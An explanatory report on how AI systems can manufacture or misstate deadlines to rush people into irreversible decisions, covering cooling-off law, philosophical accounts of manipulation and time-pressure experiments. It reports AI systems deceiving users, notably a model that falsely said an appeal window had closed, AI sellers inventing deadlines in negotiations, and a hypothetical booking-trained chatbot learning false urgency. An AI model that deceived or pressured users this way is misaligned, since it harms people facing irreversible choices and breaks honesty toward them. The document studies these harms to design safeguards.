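# Safeguards against AI systems that manipulate deadlines and urgency in irreversible human decisions

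## Deadlines, delay and irreversible decisions: the basic terms

An AI system that helps with a decision can also influence how much time the person thinks they have to make it. That influence can do the most harm when the decision is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects, or that undoing them would be about as harmful as the original loss. Many of the possible safeguards are older than AI. For example, consumer law lets people cancel certain purchases, and some health systems make patients wait between consenting to an operation and having it.

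In a hypothetical case, a woman asks the chat assistant on a private eye clinic's website about laser surgery. The assistant answers her questions, quotes £3,900 for both eyes, and says this price ends at midnight, so she should book today.

That last remark is acceptable only if the price will go up at midnight and the clinic has some reason for choosing midnight besides wanting her to hurry. The assistant must also have taken the deadline from the clinic's own records. Nobody can assume it did, because company chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Courts to Companies* (2026). The deadline could therefore be false without anyone at the clinic intending it. She also needs to know that by waiting she would lose a discount, not the operation. Much also depends on what booking commits her to. She can undo a hurried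 yes with a phone call if the clinic lets her cancel next week without charge, but if it has a free slot tomorrow morning, she might have the operation before she has time to reconsider.

### Deadlines and time pressure

A deadline is a time after which a person loses an option or the option becomes worse. A manufactured deadline is one that somebody invents, or sets mainly to hurry the person deciding. If the clinic does raise its price at midnight, but only so that its assistant can mention the increase, the deadline is both real and manufactured. An expiring offer, also called an exploding offer, is one that the offerer will withdraw unless the other side accepts it immediately or within a short time.

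A person is under time pressure when they have, or believe they have, less time than they would take to decide freely. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* similarly distinguishes a time constraint, which any deadline creates, from time pressure, which arises only when the constraint makes people feel the need to cope with limited time. The design of that experiment shows how the same limit can create pressure for some decisions but not others. In earlier research, people searching for the answer to a clinical question had needed 6.1 minutes on average (standard deviation 3.1), so the experimenters set limits of three, six and nine minutes. They expected the three-minute limit to create pressure on 84% of questions and the nine-minute limit on only 16%.

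How pressed people feel depends on the relative size of the time shortfall, not just on how many minutes they are short. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) asked people to rate the pressure they would feel given the time a task required and the time available. They compared three models of the ratings, based on the ratio of the two times, the difference between them, and the relative difference. The relative difference fitted best, both for individuals and for the group as a whole. Under a simple difference model, being an hour short for a two-hour job would feel the same as being an hour short for a week's work.

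An invented deadline can create as much time pressure as a real one for as long as the person believes it. Someone who isn't told about a real deadline feels no pressure from it, which can be worse because they may miss it. A patient whose right to appeal runs out on Friday needs to know that, so a rule that stopped AI systems from mentioning deadlines at all would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

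A system can also misstate a deadline in the other direction, by saying it has passed when it has not. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put AI customer-service agents into conversations with simulated customers, after checking that each model knew what the customer was entitled to. In one conversation, the customer asked how to appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which had been instructed to deceive, answered that the plan allowed appeals but falsely claimed that the window for this one had closed. The model lied in about 37% of the scored conversations under instructions of that kind, and in under 2% when it had only a business incentive to deny the claim. The researchers had also hoped to count explicit pressure, such as "decide now", but left it out of their scoring because the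 AI judge and the human labellers disagreed on about a third of cases. That disagreement matters for proposals to ban false urgency, because enforcing a ban requires someone to recognise it.

### Four roles for an AI system

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue any text plausibly, which includes answering a question. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that can use tools and take actions, such as filling in a form or paying a bill. AI mediation is anything either might do between a person and a decision, including informing, advising, persuading, scheduling or acting.

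The remark about midnight would mean something different coming from a different system, because the woman would have different grounds for trusting it.

The clinic's assistant is a **seller**. It works for the party that gains if she says yes, so she can give less weight to what it tells her. Systems in this role can develop urgency tactics without being scripted to use them. In *EvoEmo* (2025), AI sellers haggled in simulated negotiations while an optimisation process tuned their emotional tactics for a higher payoff. Some sellers threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed "within the next 5 rounds", or offered a better price to "immediate decision-makers". Others made false claims about the condition of the goods or the demand for them.

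Suppose she had asked a general-purpose assistant instead. It would then be an **adviser**, which people consult for their own benefit and do not expect to have a stake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that expectation is wrong. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the model with which people discussed public policy, finance or health had a covert goal. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) includes a more everyday scenario, written for a user study, in which someone asks what colour of light will help them fall asleep and the assistant works product recommendations into its answer. If such an assistant tells a user that a sale ends tonight, the user has little reason to treat this as sales talk.

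A **scheduler** decides when a message arrives, which appointments a person sees, or how long they wait for a human being. It can create time pressure without making any claim. Even a truthful reminder can create pressure if it arrives an hour before the deadline. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a shopping system that chose for each user whether a notification should stress urgency, value, novelty or what other people were buying. Clicks rose by 12.5% and the conversion rate by 8.3%, but these figures combine all four approaches, so the effect of urgency alone can't be determined from them. Making people wait is also scheduling. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer caught in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service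 Handoffs* (2026).

Finally, the system may be an **agent** acting for the person. In November 2026, Amazon brought a shopping AI to Canada that can help fill a customer's cart and buy essential products (MobileSyrup, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*, 2026). The customer may never see a seller's countdown, but it can still affect the purchase if the agent responds to it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, includes scarcity among its cues. It also describes an earlier test, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted the choices of several AI agents by large and predictable amounts.

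Real products mix these roles. Amazon's AI shops for customers in Amazon's own store, which makes it both agent and seller. Anthropic, which develops Claude, handles this by distinguishing the "operator", the business that deploys the model, from the "user", the person talking to it. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), an operator may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. The document lists "creating false urgency" among the things the model should by default never do to users, whatever the operator's instructions. These rules describe what the company wants, and the MRI conversation shows that a model can depart from them.

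### Four kinds of delay

Rules that slow decisions down have loose and overlapping names. The rules can be sorted by who must act, and when, for the decision to stand.

| Kind of delay | Who must act, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right of withdrawal | Nobody. The decision stands from the start unless the person cancels within a fixed period, for which they need no reason. | A shopper orders a coat online and has two weeks to cancel. |
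| Waiting period | Whoever carries out the act, once a compulsory interval has passed. | A surgeon may operate no sooner than a month after the patient signs the consent form. |
| Opt-in confirmation | The person deciding, for a second time, after an interval. Otherwise the agreement lapses. | A borrower signs on Monday and gets the loan only by confirming the following Monday. |
| Third-party hold | Someone outside the decision, who must release it before it takes effect. | A bank keeps back a large transfer until a member of staff has spoken to the customer. |

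"Cooling-off rule" is the general name for any rule that creates a right of withdrawal or a waiting period.

If a buyer does nothing, the purchase stands under a right of withdrawal but the agreement ends under opt-in confirmation. Buyers who have second thoughts but never act on them therefore stay bound only under the first rule. The legal scholar Peter Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, an encyclopedia entry on European law, estimated that consumers withdraw from fewer than 5% of contracts, except in distance sales, where the rate allegedly reaches 20 to 30% in some areas. The low figure is equally consistent with most buyers being content and with most of them forgetting to withdraw.

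According to Mankowski, the right exists to give consumers time to reflect away from the seller's influence. They can compare other offers, read the terms, or realize that they no longer want the product. The law presumes that buyers need this protection, and a seller cannot defeat the presumption by showing that a particular buyer was not rushed, partly because case-by-case proof would cost too much.

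Laws on cooling-off periods must also settle whether the seller can demand payment before the period ends. Mankowski argues that a contract for goods bought at a distance should take effect at once, because the buyer can inspect the goods only if the seller has to send them. In a doorstep sale the danger is a rash decision, and letting the seller demand payment during the cooling-off period would undo much of the protection, so Mankowski would give the contract no effect until the period ends. National laws in 2012 covered the full range between these two positions. The doorstep form of the right of withdrawal is already close to a waiting period, though the buyer still has to tell the seller they are withdrawing.

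A simple approval step, which is none of these four, keeps a person in the decision but does not give them any time. In October 2026 Shopify, whose software runs online shops, added a checkout in which an AI agent prepares the purchase and the buyer approves it (EconoTimes, *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*, 2026). A buyer who believes that the offer ends at midnight can approve the purchase in a second.

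### Degrees of irreversibility

A useful measure of a decision's irreversibility is how much of the earlier position a person can get back, and how hard that is. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that every action is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can change the fact that it happened, but that sense is too broad to distinguish one decision from another.

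Decisions differ in how fully they can be reversed. The buyer of a returnable coat can get nearly all the money back, losing only the postage and the time spent going to the post office. Reversing a bank transfer depends on the recipient still having the money. Once a fraudster has spent it, the sender can be repaid only if someone else, perhaps the bank, takes the loss. Money cannot fully undo an operation. Laser eye surgery, for example, permanently removes tissue from the cornea, although a second operation, with its own risks, may improve a poor result. A death cannot be reversed at all, and the person who died cannot be compensated.

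In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when the available remedy is not enough. He adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy is enough. For example, a court can award money for damaged eyesight, but only the patient knows how far short it falls.

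A decision can also become harder to reverse as time passes. The sender can easily stop a transfer before it leaves the account, but only with difficulty an hour later. The buyer can no longer return the coat once the return period closes. Reversal therefore has its own deadlines, and a system that controls timing can let them pass as easily as it can invent others.

Investment theory suggests that a slightly irreversible decision can need much more care than a fully reversible one. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* uses a simple model to compare investments across the whole range of reversibility. It finds that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with completely reversible ones. An investor who can leave for free doesn't need to look ahead, and can stay in while the project covers its costs and leave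 when it does not. If leaving costs anything, the investor has a reason to think before going in. Part of the value of that thinking time is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty and a chance to learn more, and its existence does not settle whether forcing people to wait is justified.

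A right to cancel is most useful when what was exchanged can be returned, because withdrawal ends the contract and each side then hands back what it has received. The exceptions in the European rules that Mankowski surveyed reflected this limit. Some were based on the fact that a buyer cannot return information after learning it. Under the distance-selling rules of the time, buyers of a service could lose the right once the provider had begun work with their consent. For financial services sold at a distance, the right ended if the contract had been fulfilled at the customer's express request. Mankowski thought the exception for services was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, and suspected that it resulted from lobbying.

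Exceptions like these give sellers a reason to rush customers, because a customer who asks for an immediate start has less time to cancel, or none. Even a right of withdrawal with no exceptions would do little for the woman at the eye clinic if she books at five to midnight and has surgery the next morning. On the third day she could still cancel the contract and perhaps recover her £3,900, but that would not reverse the change to her corneas. She can avoid the operation only by cancelling before it, and a right of withdrawal does not by itself delay the surgery. A waiting period does, and opt-in confirmation or a hold can too, provided that the surgeon cannot start until it ends.

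## When a claim of urgency is manipulation

Safeguards that slow decisions also delay people who face legitimate deadlines, so it matters whether a deadline is legitimate. Checking that the deadline is true is not enough, because a clinic can unfairly rush a patient without telling her anything false.

### Four ways to manipulate time

The simplest way to manipulate someone with urgency is to invent a deadline. The eye clinic's assistant says the price ends at midnight, though it will be the same tomorrow. This trick is much older than computers. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2024) argues that digital scams are not inherently more deceptive than older ones, but that they cost much less to run. A con artist once had to spend hours finding a victim and learning their weaknesses. Software can now do this for each additional victim at almost no extra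 cost.

A seller can also exaggerate how soon a real deadline falls or what depends on it. The assistant might say the price goes up tonight when it goes up on Friday. Or the price might really go up tonight, but only by £50, and the assistant talks as though the woman would lose her chance of surgery.

Someone with power over the terms can set a real deadline to hurry the other person, and everything that person hears about it may be true.

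Finally, whoever controls the information can deliver it so late that a genuine deadline leaves too little time to think. Suppose a clinic is raising a patient's price on Friday because its costs are going up, and it has had a document about her personal risks ready since Monday. If it sends her the document at eleven on Thursday night, she has an hour to read it before the price goes up.

An invented or exaggerated deadline changes what the woman believes about her situation. A real deadline set to hurry her, or a document held back, changes the situation itself, and philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation in the same sense. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police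 officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him when the officer asks. Claudia Mills, another philosopher, would apply the word "manipulation" only to some cases in which one person influences another's mind, as the man does with the officer. The woman with an hour to read is more like the psychiatrist, because she may understand exactly what is happening and still have no good way to respond.

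### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they happen in the open. A persuader offers reasons, while a coercer restricts someone's options until only one is rational. Deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to hide an influence, so an invented deadline is a clear case of manipulation.

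The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation happens openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but guilt still makes her cancel the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on how alert the buyer is. Susser and colleagues accept something close to this. They would say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, because a person who notices an influence can allow for it.

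This dispute affects what to do about countdown timers. A shopper may know that a timer is a sales device and hurry anyway. If timers are manipulative only when shoppers don't recognize them as sales devices, teaching shoppers to recognize them would solve the problem. Klenk thinks the burden shouldn't fall on shoppers.

Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind the influence is meant to produce. His 1996 paper describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. A false deadline can cause all three faults. The woman wrongly believes the price is about to rise, thinks about the discount instead of her corneas, and feels more alarm than £50 warrants.

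*Interpersonal Manipulation*, which criticises the account, points out that the relevant norms are the influencer's own. A receptionist who repeats the false deadline in good faith is therefore mistaken but not manipulative, although the woman is just as misled. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting state of mind is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

Nagging and other pressure are harder for Noggle to explain, because they can work without creating any false belief. His more recent theory, the subject of a 2025 book and of Noggle's *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is to act against one's better judgement. The woman might know she should sleep on it but book anyway to end the strain. Noggle says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that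 it remains to be seen whether this explanation of pressure will convince people.

On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for it to that person. Manipulation therefore requires neither secrecy nor error. Klenk suggests testing for it with a counterfactual question, such as whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have sent users the same notifications if these had not shown anyone a reason to meditate. If they would have, perhaps because the notifications keep people using the app, the designers acted manipulatively. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) calls it "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care.

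Much ordinary selling is manipulative by this standard, because sellers seldom aim to show buyers their reasons. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means a regulator could not use his account alone to decide which deadlines to forbid.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to five invented cases. The verdicts follow from the definitions, though the philosophers might dispute some of the verdicts.

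| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon truthfully warns that waiting until morning could cost the patient part of the bowel. | No | No | Only if the surgeon does not care whether the warning shows the patient a reason |
| A hotel website truthfully says "one room left", but counts only one type of room. | Yes, if guests can't easily find out about the other rooms | Yes, if the site means guests to think the hotel is nearly full | Yes, if the site uses the message simply because it raises bookings |
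| A job offer expires tonight because the employer says so. | No | Only if it works by making the candidate act against their own judgement | Yes, if the employer chose the deadline simply because it gets acceptances |
| A chatbot trained on sales figures has learned to stress urgency, though nobody intended it to. | No, for lack of intention | No, for lack of intention | Yes, on Klenk's 2024 version |
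| A scheduling system delivers a file an hour before the deadline. | Yes, if somebody chose the hour for its effect and hid that | Unclear | Yes, if the timing serves to get agreement |

Fear alone does not make a message manipulative. The surgeon's warning frightens the patient, but the fear fits the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new. But a surgeon who overstates the risk to get a signature is exaggerating a deadline, even if the operation is the best choice.

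Two surgeons might give the same true warning, one to inform the patient and the other only because it gets consent forms signed quickly. On Klenk's account, only the second is manipulative. Klenk accepts a similar verdict about a politician who uses good arguments merely because they win votes. This consequence is awkward because the patient needs the warning equally from either surgeon, so a safeguard should not suppress it.

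The hotel's message is true but can still mislead. It helps someone who wants that exact type of room, but someone who would take any room may wrongly conclude that the hotel is almost full. Anyone checking such a message has to consider what readers are likely to infer from it. On the hidden-influence account, it also matters whether the other rooms appear on the same page or several clicks away.

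The accounts disagree most about the job offer. The employer hides nothing, and the candidate is right to think the job will be gone tomorrow. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and distorts how they choose. The deadline does the reverse by removing the option of accepting tomorrow. It is hardly coercion if the candidate can reasonably say no, but it comes closer for someone with rent due and no other offer.

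Some philosophers treat pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. By that standard, the employer is probably manipulating the candidate. The employer's reason for the deadline also matters. If the second-choice candidate has to answer another company by morning, the employer can tell the first candidate, who then knows that waiting could lose the employer its second choice. Whether expiring offers lead people to choose badly is an empirical question.

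In the scheduler's case, suppose the file is a consent document that a patient has one hour to read before confirming an operation. If the hospital's system sends all documents in one nightly batch to save computing power, nobody is using the timing to influence her, and it isn't manipulation under any of the three accounts. If someone picked the hour because hurried patients ask fewer questions, the influence is hidden, since she can't easily learn how long the document had been ready. Noggle's 1996 account fits this version poorly because she may have no false beliefs. Massimo Renzo's definition of manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons fits better.

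### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Suppose the eye clinic trained its assistant by rewarding conversations that ended in a booking. Conversations that mentioned deadlines led to more bookings, so the assistant learned to mention them more often, although nobody at the clinic had asked for that. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a system can learn manipulation its designers never intended. It can imitate manipulative passages in the human writing used to train it, or it can be optimised for a human response, such as clicks or approval, that manipulation increases.

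On one definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward. For example, an assistant may be rewarded when a woman makes a booking. Its message affects how long she thinks she has, her belief affects whether she books, and the booking produces the reward. Her belief lies on that path, so the assistant has an incentive to influence it. The assistant may not act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover that urgency works.

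The objection to calling this manipulation is that the word ordinarily implies a purpose, and that too much would count as manipulation without that requirement. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man whose sudden desire to get drunk and relive a past relationship is triggered by another person. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. The article still expresses hope for a definition that requires no intention and excludes cases like this one.

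A claim of urgency can arguably be manipulation even if nobody intended it to be, because an influence can have a function that nobody intended. Klenk gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel. Its design serves to keep customers locked in, whether or not anyone meant it to. Carroll and colleagues likewise attribute intent to a system if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning towards some objective, and they say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

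One approach they discuss is to check whether a system adapts when its actions start to have different effects. The clinic's engineers could stop rewarding bookings that customers later cancel, retrain the assistant, and see whether it mentions deadlines less. If it does, it probably mentioned them before because doing so produced bookings. That would also distinguish the assistant from the person who upset Daniel, since nothing had selected that person's influence for its effect.

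Some philosophers take middle positions, saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Others blame the designer for taking too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have both an incentive and an intention to manipulate through its designer, but concedes that intention becomes more complicated when the system acts autonomously.

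In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That argument is hard to apply to today's language models, which can explain the case for waiting when asked. By 2024, Klenk saw a key challenge in keeping the account of manipulation from classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

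The functional view is more useful for designing safeguards, because engineers can test what a behaviour is for without settling whether the system has intentions. The clinic may not stay innocent for long anyway, since its managers have chosen the urgency once they read the transcripts and keep the assistant running because bookings are up.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that manipulation can cause. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm happens only if the person changes a belief or an action in a way that is bad for them. If the woman books because of a false deadline and is delighted with her new eyesight, she has suffered only process harm. The patient whose document arrived in the nightly batch might have an operation she would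 otherwise have refused, which is a bad outcome even though nobody manipulated her.

Philosophers disagree about why manipulating someone is harmful. A common answer is that it takes away autonomy, but Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it leaves its target worse off.

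When a decision is irreversible, a bad outcome comes to light too late to prevent. Testers can check for manipulative tactics earlier, before anyone relies on the model, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues give for measuring process harm. These tactics are an imperfect warning sign, though, because in their experiments the models' use of them did not consistently predict how far people were swayed.

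### Four questions about a deadline

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some, such as Shlomo Cohen, think no strict definition is possible. Barnhill has argued that applied ethics often needs only to identify the particular feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. For deadlines, this can mostly be done with four questions.

One test of a claim of urgency is whether the deadline is true. The clinic's records should show that the price changes, when it changes and by how much. The test should also cover what a reader would naturally conclude from the claim, because the hotel's "one room left" would pass if only its literal wording were checked.

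Knowing who set a deadline can help show whether it is manipulative. The surgeon's deadline comes from the patient's illness, while the clinic set its own and profits from a quick decision. Businesses have ordinary reasons for setting deadlines, so this alone doesn't prove manipulation, but the clinic should be able to give a reason other than wanting a quick answer.

One test of a deadline is whether it would move if the person asked. If a seller says a price ends on Friday but still gives it to anyone who phones on Saturday, the deadline constrains only the people who believe it. Testers posing as customers can check this. But a refusal doesn't prove that the deadline is honest, because an employer who wants to hurry candidates can turn down every request for more time.

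To work out when the patient could have been told, the hospital needs a record of when the document was ready as well as when it was sent. If it was ready on Monday and arrived an hour before Thursday's deadline, the patient lost three days to think, whether or not anyone planned it. The hospital could give her those days back by moving the deadline to Sunday.

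## How time pressure and expiring offers change choices

Losing time to think harms a patient only if it changes her decision or makes it worse. Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from experiments in which psychologists and economists hurried volunteers through small choices, such as which snack to eat or whether to take a gamble. Hurried people generally make more mistakes, but it is much less clear that hurry pushes them in one direction, such as towards taking risks or saying yes. Expiring offers, by contrast, can change the choice of someone who makes no mistake.

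### Speed and accuracy

Species from insects to primates tend to decide less accurately when they decide faster, as Heitz reports in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2014). *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa* describes an experiment in which people had to pick the correct banana from several on a screen. When told to decide slowly, they typically took about 1.8 seconds and got 86% right, but when told to decide quickly, they took about 1.0 second and got 71% right.

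Psychologists often explain this trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, midway between two boundaries, one for each option. Each moment adds a little evidence, which favours the better option on average but varies at random. The person chooses the option whose boundary the tally reaches first.

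Three quantities determine how often the person gets it wrong. The strength of the evidence, v, is how far the tally moves towards the better option per unit of time, on average. The amount of evidence required, a, is the distance between the two boundaries, so a cautious person has a larger a. The noise, s, is the size of the random variation. If the tally starts exactly midway, the probability of an error is

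1 / (1 + exp(va/s²))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose v and s are both 1. Someone who requires a = 2 makes an error with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If a deadline makes her settle for a = 1, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

*An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, 2025) gives a matching formula for average decision time, excluding the time needed to take in the question and respond. With v = s = 1, it is (a/2) × (1 − exp(−a)) / (1 + exp(−a)). Lowering a from 2 to 1 cuts this time from 0.76 units to 0.23, so the hurried person spends 70% less time thinking, but her error rate more than doubles.

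In this model, the first cuts in thinking time add much less error per unit of time saved than later ones. Lowering a from 4 to 2 saves 1.17 units of time and raises the error rate by ten percentage points, from about 2% to 12%. Lowering it from 2 to 1 saves only 0.53 units and adds fifteen points. A mild deadline might therefore do a careful person little harm, but a tight one could do a lot.

The model also fits choices based on personal taste, which have no correct answer. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, asked eight students to go without food for three hours, rate 50 snacks, and choose between pairs of them 750 times in each of two sessions. The students knew they would have to eat one of their choices. They picked the snack they had rated higher 83.2% of the time in the session where they answered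 only once they were sure, and 75.7% of the time in the session where they answered as fast as they could. Their average response times were 0.57 and 0.43 seconds, respectively.

Individual students varied widely around those averages. One student's accuracy fell from 86% to 64% under pressure, while another's rose from 67% to 81%. The researchers fitted the model to the data and found that pressure had changed both how much evidence the students required and how much the strength of the evidence varied from one choice to the next.

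The worked example may understate the damage because it changes only a. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, when instructions stressed speed, people judging the direction of a moving pattern both collected weaker evidence (lower v) and settled for less of it (lower a). If v fell from 1 to 0.5 while a fell from 2 to 1, the error rate would rise from 12% to 38%. The drop in v was statistically significant only at the start of training, so it seems not to have affected people who had practised the task.

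### Simpler ways of choosing

Someone short of time can also change how she chooses. Suppose the woman considering laser surgery has a list of five clinics. To be thorough, she could score every clinic on attributes such as price, aftercare and the surgeon's record, weight each score by the attribute's importance, and add up the totals. A quicker method is to start with the most important attribute, drop every clinic that falls below some standard on it, then repeat with the next attribute until one clinic remains. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects.

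Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a computer simulation to test which decision methods stay accurate when time is short. They broke ten methods into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and limited how many steps each could use. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a random pick and 1 is the choice that thorough weighing would produce with no limit. With a limit of 50 steps, thorough weighing dropped from 1 to about 0.2 in one type of problem. Elimination by aspects dropped only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average, and was the most accurate method in three of the four types of problem.

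Weighing options thoroughly works badly under a tight deadline because time runs out before some of them are considered. Someone choosing a clinic, for example, would then do better to look briefly at every clinic than to study two in full. So a person who simplifies under pressure may be responding sensibly, although she would still do better with more time.

The researchers then had 16 students make a series of choices, each among four gambles. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes that opened when a student moved the mouse over them. Students had unlimited time for some decisions and 15 seconds for others, counted down by an on-screen clock that slowly disappeared. Under the time limit, they opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, and there were signs that they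 more often compared all the gambles on one attribute instead of studying each gamble in turn.

On a similar scale of accuracy, the students scored 0.62 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. Nearly all of the gap came from the first half of the session, before they had adapted to the limit. That is reassuring about decisions people make often, such as buying groceries, but few people choose an eye surgery clinic often enough to get practice at doing it against a deadline.

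When people switch to simpler methods of choosing, whoever decides which attribute stands out also gains more influence over the choice. If the clinic's assistant ties the deadline to the price, a hurried buyer may compare clinics on price and never look at their complication rates. Payne and colleagues did not test this, since their students could easily see which outcome was most likely.

### Whether hurry makes people take risks

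Four decades of experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure makes people bolder or more cautious. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 measured effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Under time pressure, people took more risks in 82 of the effects (38.5%) and fewer in the other 131 (61.5%).

Belli and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences between the situations. Time pressure led to more risk-taking when the limit was absolute, such as seven seconds, than when it was relative, such as a fraction of a person's usual time. It led to less risk-taking when the limit was ambiguous than when it was objective. People also took fewer risks when they read a description of the risk instead of learning about it from experience, and when the outcomes appeared as losses instead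 of gains. Based on these results, a buyer could respond differently to "this price ends soon" than to "this price ends at midnight."

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four of the larger experiments, with just over 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. In a typical Swedish question, a participant could take 40 kronor for certain or a 50% chance of 100 kronor. Other questions offered the same kind of choice between losses. One group had to answer within seven seconds, and another had to wait at least seven seconds, or 20 in Austria, before answering.

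The hurried group gambled less than the delayed group when there was money to win, and more when there was money to lose. The last of the four experiments suggests that the difference over losses arose because delay made people gamble less, rather than because hurry made them gamble more. It included a third group, who could answer whenever they liked, and when there was money to lose, this group gambled almost exactly as often as the hurried group.

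Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, found almost the reverse pattern. They gave each of 40 students a personal time limit based on how long the student had taken in practice. Under time pressure, the students gambled less when facing losses. They tended to gamble more when facing gains, though that difference could have been chance. In a second experiment, 49 people learned the odds by sampling the options, and time pressure made no difference to the risks they took.

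| Comparison | Share gambling, gains | Share gambling, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments: hurried against delayed | 61% against 67% | 53% against 46% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, last experiment: hurried against free | 60% against 64% | 45% against 45% |
| Wegier and Spaniol, described odds: high pressure against low | 40% against 34% | 32% against 38% |

This research does not show that time pressure biases choices in a single direction. Even if it did, we could not infer whether a deadline increases bookings, because booking and waiting both carry risks. Booking laser surgery risks a bad result, while waiting risks losing the discount, so a person who became more cautious when hurried might do either.

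There is better evidence that time pressure makes choices inconsistent. In the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, each participant chose several times between the same gamble and a different certain sum. Someone who turns down a certain 45 kronor in order to gamble but accepts a certain 40 is being inconsistent. Between 17% and 29% of hurried participants made contradictory choices of this kind, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait. This inconsistency is itself a concern for someone making a single irreversible choice, because she might have chosen differently an hour later with the same facts.

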